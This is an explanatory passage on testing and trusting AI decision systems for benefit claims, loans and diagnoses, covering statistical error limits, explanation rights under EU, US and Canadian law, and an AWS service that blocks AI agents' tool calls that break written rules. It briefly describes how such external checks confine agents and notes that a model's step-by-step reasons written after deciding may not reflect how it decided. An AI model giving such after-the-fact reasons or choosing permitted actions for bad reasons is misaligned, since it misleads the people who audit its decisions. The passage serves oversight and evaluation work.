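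Even 3,000 cases provide little evidence about small groups. If 2% of applicants are apprentices, the sample will contain about 60 of them. If the system decides all 60 cases correctly, the office can conclude only that the error rate for apprentices is below about 5%. To learn more, the office would have to collect extra apprentice files and report their results separately.

Testing each part of the budget separately is difficult because the doubts add up as well as the errors. If five limits each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all five hold is only 75%. Raising each to 99% restores the overall 95%, but supporting a 0.1% limit then takes a test of about 4,600 cases with no errors. Testing finished decisions directly takes fewer cases. For example, finding 25 wrong decisions among 1,000 issued supports a claim that the rate of wrong decisions is below 3.6%. The separate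 tests are still useful for finding out which part to repair.

The evidence also goes out of date when the rules, the model or the applicants change, so the office could recheck 200 issued decisions every month. If the true error rate were 3.6%, it would find about seven errors in a typical month and 13 or more in only about 3% of months. Thirteen errors would therefore be a sensible threshold for pausing the system to investigate.

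### What the law requires

People harmed by an automated decision often have a legal right to the reasons for it, and the details of that right determine whether checked steps are enough.

The leading case in the European Union is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. The Court held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data.

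This comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. A chain of valid steps that the model wrote after deciding would not describe the procedure that produced the result, even if a solver had verified every step. However, the Court's case concerned a credit score, and it is still unclear what would count as the "principles" that a large language model applied. A lender takes less legal risk if a solver or ordinary software computes the decision from written rules.

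The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So it isn't enough for builders of verified systems to send a solver's certificate or the full chain of thought. A one-page report like Charlie's is much closer to what the Court described.

For profiling, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A solver can calculate this exactly. Amara's repayments are $1,350 and the limit is 40% of income, so she would have passed with a monthly income of $3,375. Her salary is $3,000, but she earns $3,500 with overtime, so she can see that the lender must have left the overtime out and can challenge the decision on that basis.

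A company can't withhold all of this information by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An office that buys a system from a vendor should make sure the contract allows such disclosure.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person uses a system's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and no others, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The list, which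 artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits and systems that assess creditworthiness, so the right would cover both Charlie and Amara.

An office can plan on Article 86 taking practical effect in December 2027, although it formally applies from the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states about the proposed delay, explains that Article 86 has no practical effect until the classification rules apply, since no system counts as high-risk before then. The presentation is not binding law, but its reasoning also fits the final text.

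A public authority whose system is already in use by that date has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private lender's existing system comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore avoid the new duties for years by keeping an old system's design largely unchanged, although the GDPR would still apply to decisions made solely by automated means.

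In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, though the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. These rules require less detail than the EU Court does, but much the same honesty. If Amara's postcode led to her refusal, a notice citing her 45% repayment share would misstate the reason, even if the 45% is correct.

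Canada's rules for banks and insurers place duties on the institution but give customers no new rights. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal regulator, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, have people independent of the developers review it, and monitor it in use. A log of checked steps would help the reviewers but can't replace their review. An assurance case with measured error rates would supply much more of what the guideline calls for.

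### Checking an agent's actions

The newest commercial product in this area checks something other than reasoning. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to the actions of AI agents. As Pogorelec (2026) describes in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it works roughly like this:

1. An agent can use no tools or network destinations until the company allows them.
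2. The company selects documents, such as procedures and security standards, and a language model drafts rules from them.
3. Greenlight looks for conflicts between the rules and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach.
4. Staff see which recorded actions a proposed rule would have blocked, and approve or reject it.
5. From then on, the service checks each tool call against the approved rules and blocks any violation. This happens outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change or bypass the rules.

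Greenlight doesn't consider an agent's reasons when it decides whether to block a call. If an airline requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500, Greenlight should block an agent's attempt to refund $800 without it. But if the agent misreads the fare conditions and refunds $400 to someone who isn't entitled to it, the call goes through unless the company has also written a rule about entitlement and the system has the facts to apply it.

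An office might reasonably prefer this arrangement because the rules need to cover only the agent's actions, and the checker receives those actions as structured data, such as an amount and an account number, so the agent's free-form reasoning doesn't have to be translated. A language model still derives the rules from documents, so they need the same review as any rule book.

It also partly changes Garman's arithmetic. Suppose four in five of an agent's mistakes would break a written rule, and the agent recovers whenever the service blocks a call. The error rate per loop then falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 loops without an error rises from 37% to 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the agent makes at least one mistake that no written rule covers.

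The planned uses are in regulated industries, and the companies themselves are the source for these plans. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit software, hopes to confirm that its agents comply with the thousands of requirements that government agencies, investors and banks set for lenders. It also hopes to record the reasons for each decision. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policies. An audit trail from Greenlight could show LoanLogics which rules an action satisfied. An auditor could use it to check whether the action was permitted, but an agent can choose a permitted action for a bad reason.

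In Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026), AWS's Garman tells consulting firms that customers need the firms' knowledge of the business to put such tools to work. This fits the Catala teams' finding that writing the rules was the slow part.

Greenlight was released days ago, and no independent evaluation of it seems to exist yet. The published error rates for AWS's older Automated Reasoning checks come from AWS's own researchers. A mortgage company that wants to rely on either service will have to test it on its own files.

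### Inspecting the reasoning or testing the outcomes

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether high-stakes decisions need reasoning that humans can inspect. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they do. She objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler account of it. An account that matched the model perfectly could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and readers can't tell which decisions those are.

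Rudin also argues that opaque models are not more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well. Anyone can read three rules and notice a mistake in the data, but Rudin describes a prisoner who was refused parole after an error in his COMPAS inputs that was hard to detect and contest.

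A system that computes benefits from published rules does well by this standard, at least once the facts have been established. A language model that decides first and then writes steps for a solver to check does badly, because those steps are a separate account written after the decision. Checking their logic doesn't make them a more accurate record of how the model decided.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite view about medicine in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding it. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that evidence that a system is reliable for a defined task protects patients better than a requirement that its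 decisions be explained.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors should not rely on an AI system's explanations for reassurance about a particular patient. Many imaging systems highlight the part of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis. A bright patch over the lung shows which area affected the system's output but not what the system found there, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues think such methods can help developers find faults in a system, but to reassure doctors they recommend thorough testing on data from inside and outside the hospital.

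They criticize a different kind of explanation, since written steps contain claims that someone can check. But user studies of written explanations partly support their criticism, because people often accepted wrong answers that came with plausible-sounding reasons.

Outcome testing can also miss dangerous errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. This rule would have improved the model's score on further records from the same hospitals, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule.

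London would answer that records are a poor test and that a trial on real admissions would have exposed the danger. That seems right, but it makes his position more demanding than it first appears. The evidence for aspirin comes from trials that followed patients, whereas much of the evidence for AI systems comes from old records.

Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone finds out that a decision was wrong. A missed blood clot usually shows up in later scans or in the patient's health, so testing outcomes is possible and should come first. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Nobody learns whether Amara, who was refused, would have repaid, so a lender that refuses good customers will see nothing wrong in its figures. A benefits claim has no later outcome to check, because the right answer is whatever the rules give on the true facts. The only way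 to test the decision is to inspect the rules and facts and compare the result with them.

### When to rely on it

For any of these uses, a system can decide alone, decide only some cases, prepare work for a person, or have no part in the decision.

| | Benefits claim | Loan | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may decide alone | Approvals, if registers confirm the facts | Cases under a fixed income rule, if changing the postcode changes nothing | Only after trials on patients, whatever the step checks show |
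| A person shares the work | A caseworker decides every proposed refusal | Staff confirm income when a realistic correction would reverse the result | Software checks doses and required tests, and a doctor decides |
| Don't rely on it | One disputed judgment settles the case | A model weighs up the applicant without written rules | "Verified" is the reason for ruling out an illness |

A benefits office needs separate evidence for approvals and refusals. If the system issues 6,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals, the overall error limit of 3.6% allows 288 wrong decisions. All of them could be refusals, which would make more than 14% of refusals wrong. A wrong approval costs public money, and sometimes leaves a family in debt when the office asks for the money back. A wrong refusal can leave a family without money for rent, and they may never complain. The office could start by automating only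 approvals, and consider automating clear refusals, such as for an applicant aged 40, after a test of several hundred of them finds no errors.

The system should be compared with the existing service, not with perfection. The US Department of Agriculture put payment errors in the federal food assistance programme at 10.93% of benefits paid in fiscal year 2024, counting overpayments and underpayments. That figure measures money rather than decisions, so it can't be compared directly with 3.6%. But it shows that an office with careful human staff may have a lot of room for improvement, and that refusing to use a better system also harms applicants.

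An office that isn't ready for any of this could use the system only to route claims to the right caseworker. The AI Act Service Desk treats a system that only recommends who should assess an application as outside the high-risk category for benefits. If the system also approves easy claims, it is evaluating eligibility, and the high-risk rules apply.

For the loan, the lender can use the solver to calculate how large a mistake would reverse each result. Amara's refusal holds unless her income is at least 12.5% higher than the recorded $3,000. If the lender's audits show that missing overtime or bonuses often exceed that, staff should check her payslips before sending the refusal. An applicant whose repayments are 90% of income needs no such check. The lender should not rely on the system as long as changing an applicant's postcode can change the decision, even if every chain of reasoning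 passes verification.

The GDPR also limits when EU lenders can fully automate a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can demand that a person step in, so the lender must still employ people with the time and authority to reverse an automated refusal.

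Suppose the model in the diagnosis example concludes that the patient with chest pain after a long flight has no clot in her lung. A solver can't verify that conclusion, but it can check that the file contains the tests a guideline requires, that the arithmetic is right and that a proposed dose suits her weight and kidney function. These checks are useful because such mistakes hurt patients and are tedious for doctors to look for.

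Before a hospital lets the system rule out clots by itself, it needs to know how many clots the system misses. If one in ten patients with these symptoms has a clot, a test on 3,000 patients will include about 300 with clots. Finding all 300 would support a miss rate below 1%, and supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 30,000 patients. The hospital also has to scan or follow up the patients whom the system cleared, or it won't learn about the clots the system missed. Many hospitals will need to pool their results to test enough patients.

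European patients will have fewer rights to an explanation than benefit claimants. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's main requirements for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028, but its right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only Annex III systems and so doesn't cover a diagnostic device as such. The GDPR right to an explanation doesn't normally apply either if a doctor makes the final decision.

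The doctor is therefore the patient's main protection, and she needs to be allowed to overrule the system even if she can't find a faulty step. If she still suspects a clot after reading a chain of reasoning that passed every check, she should order the scan.
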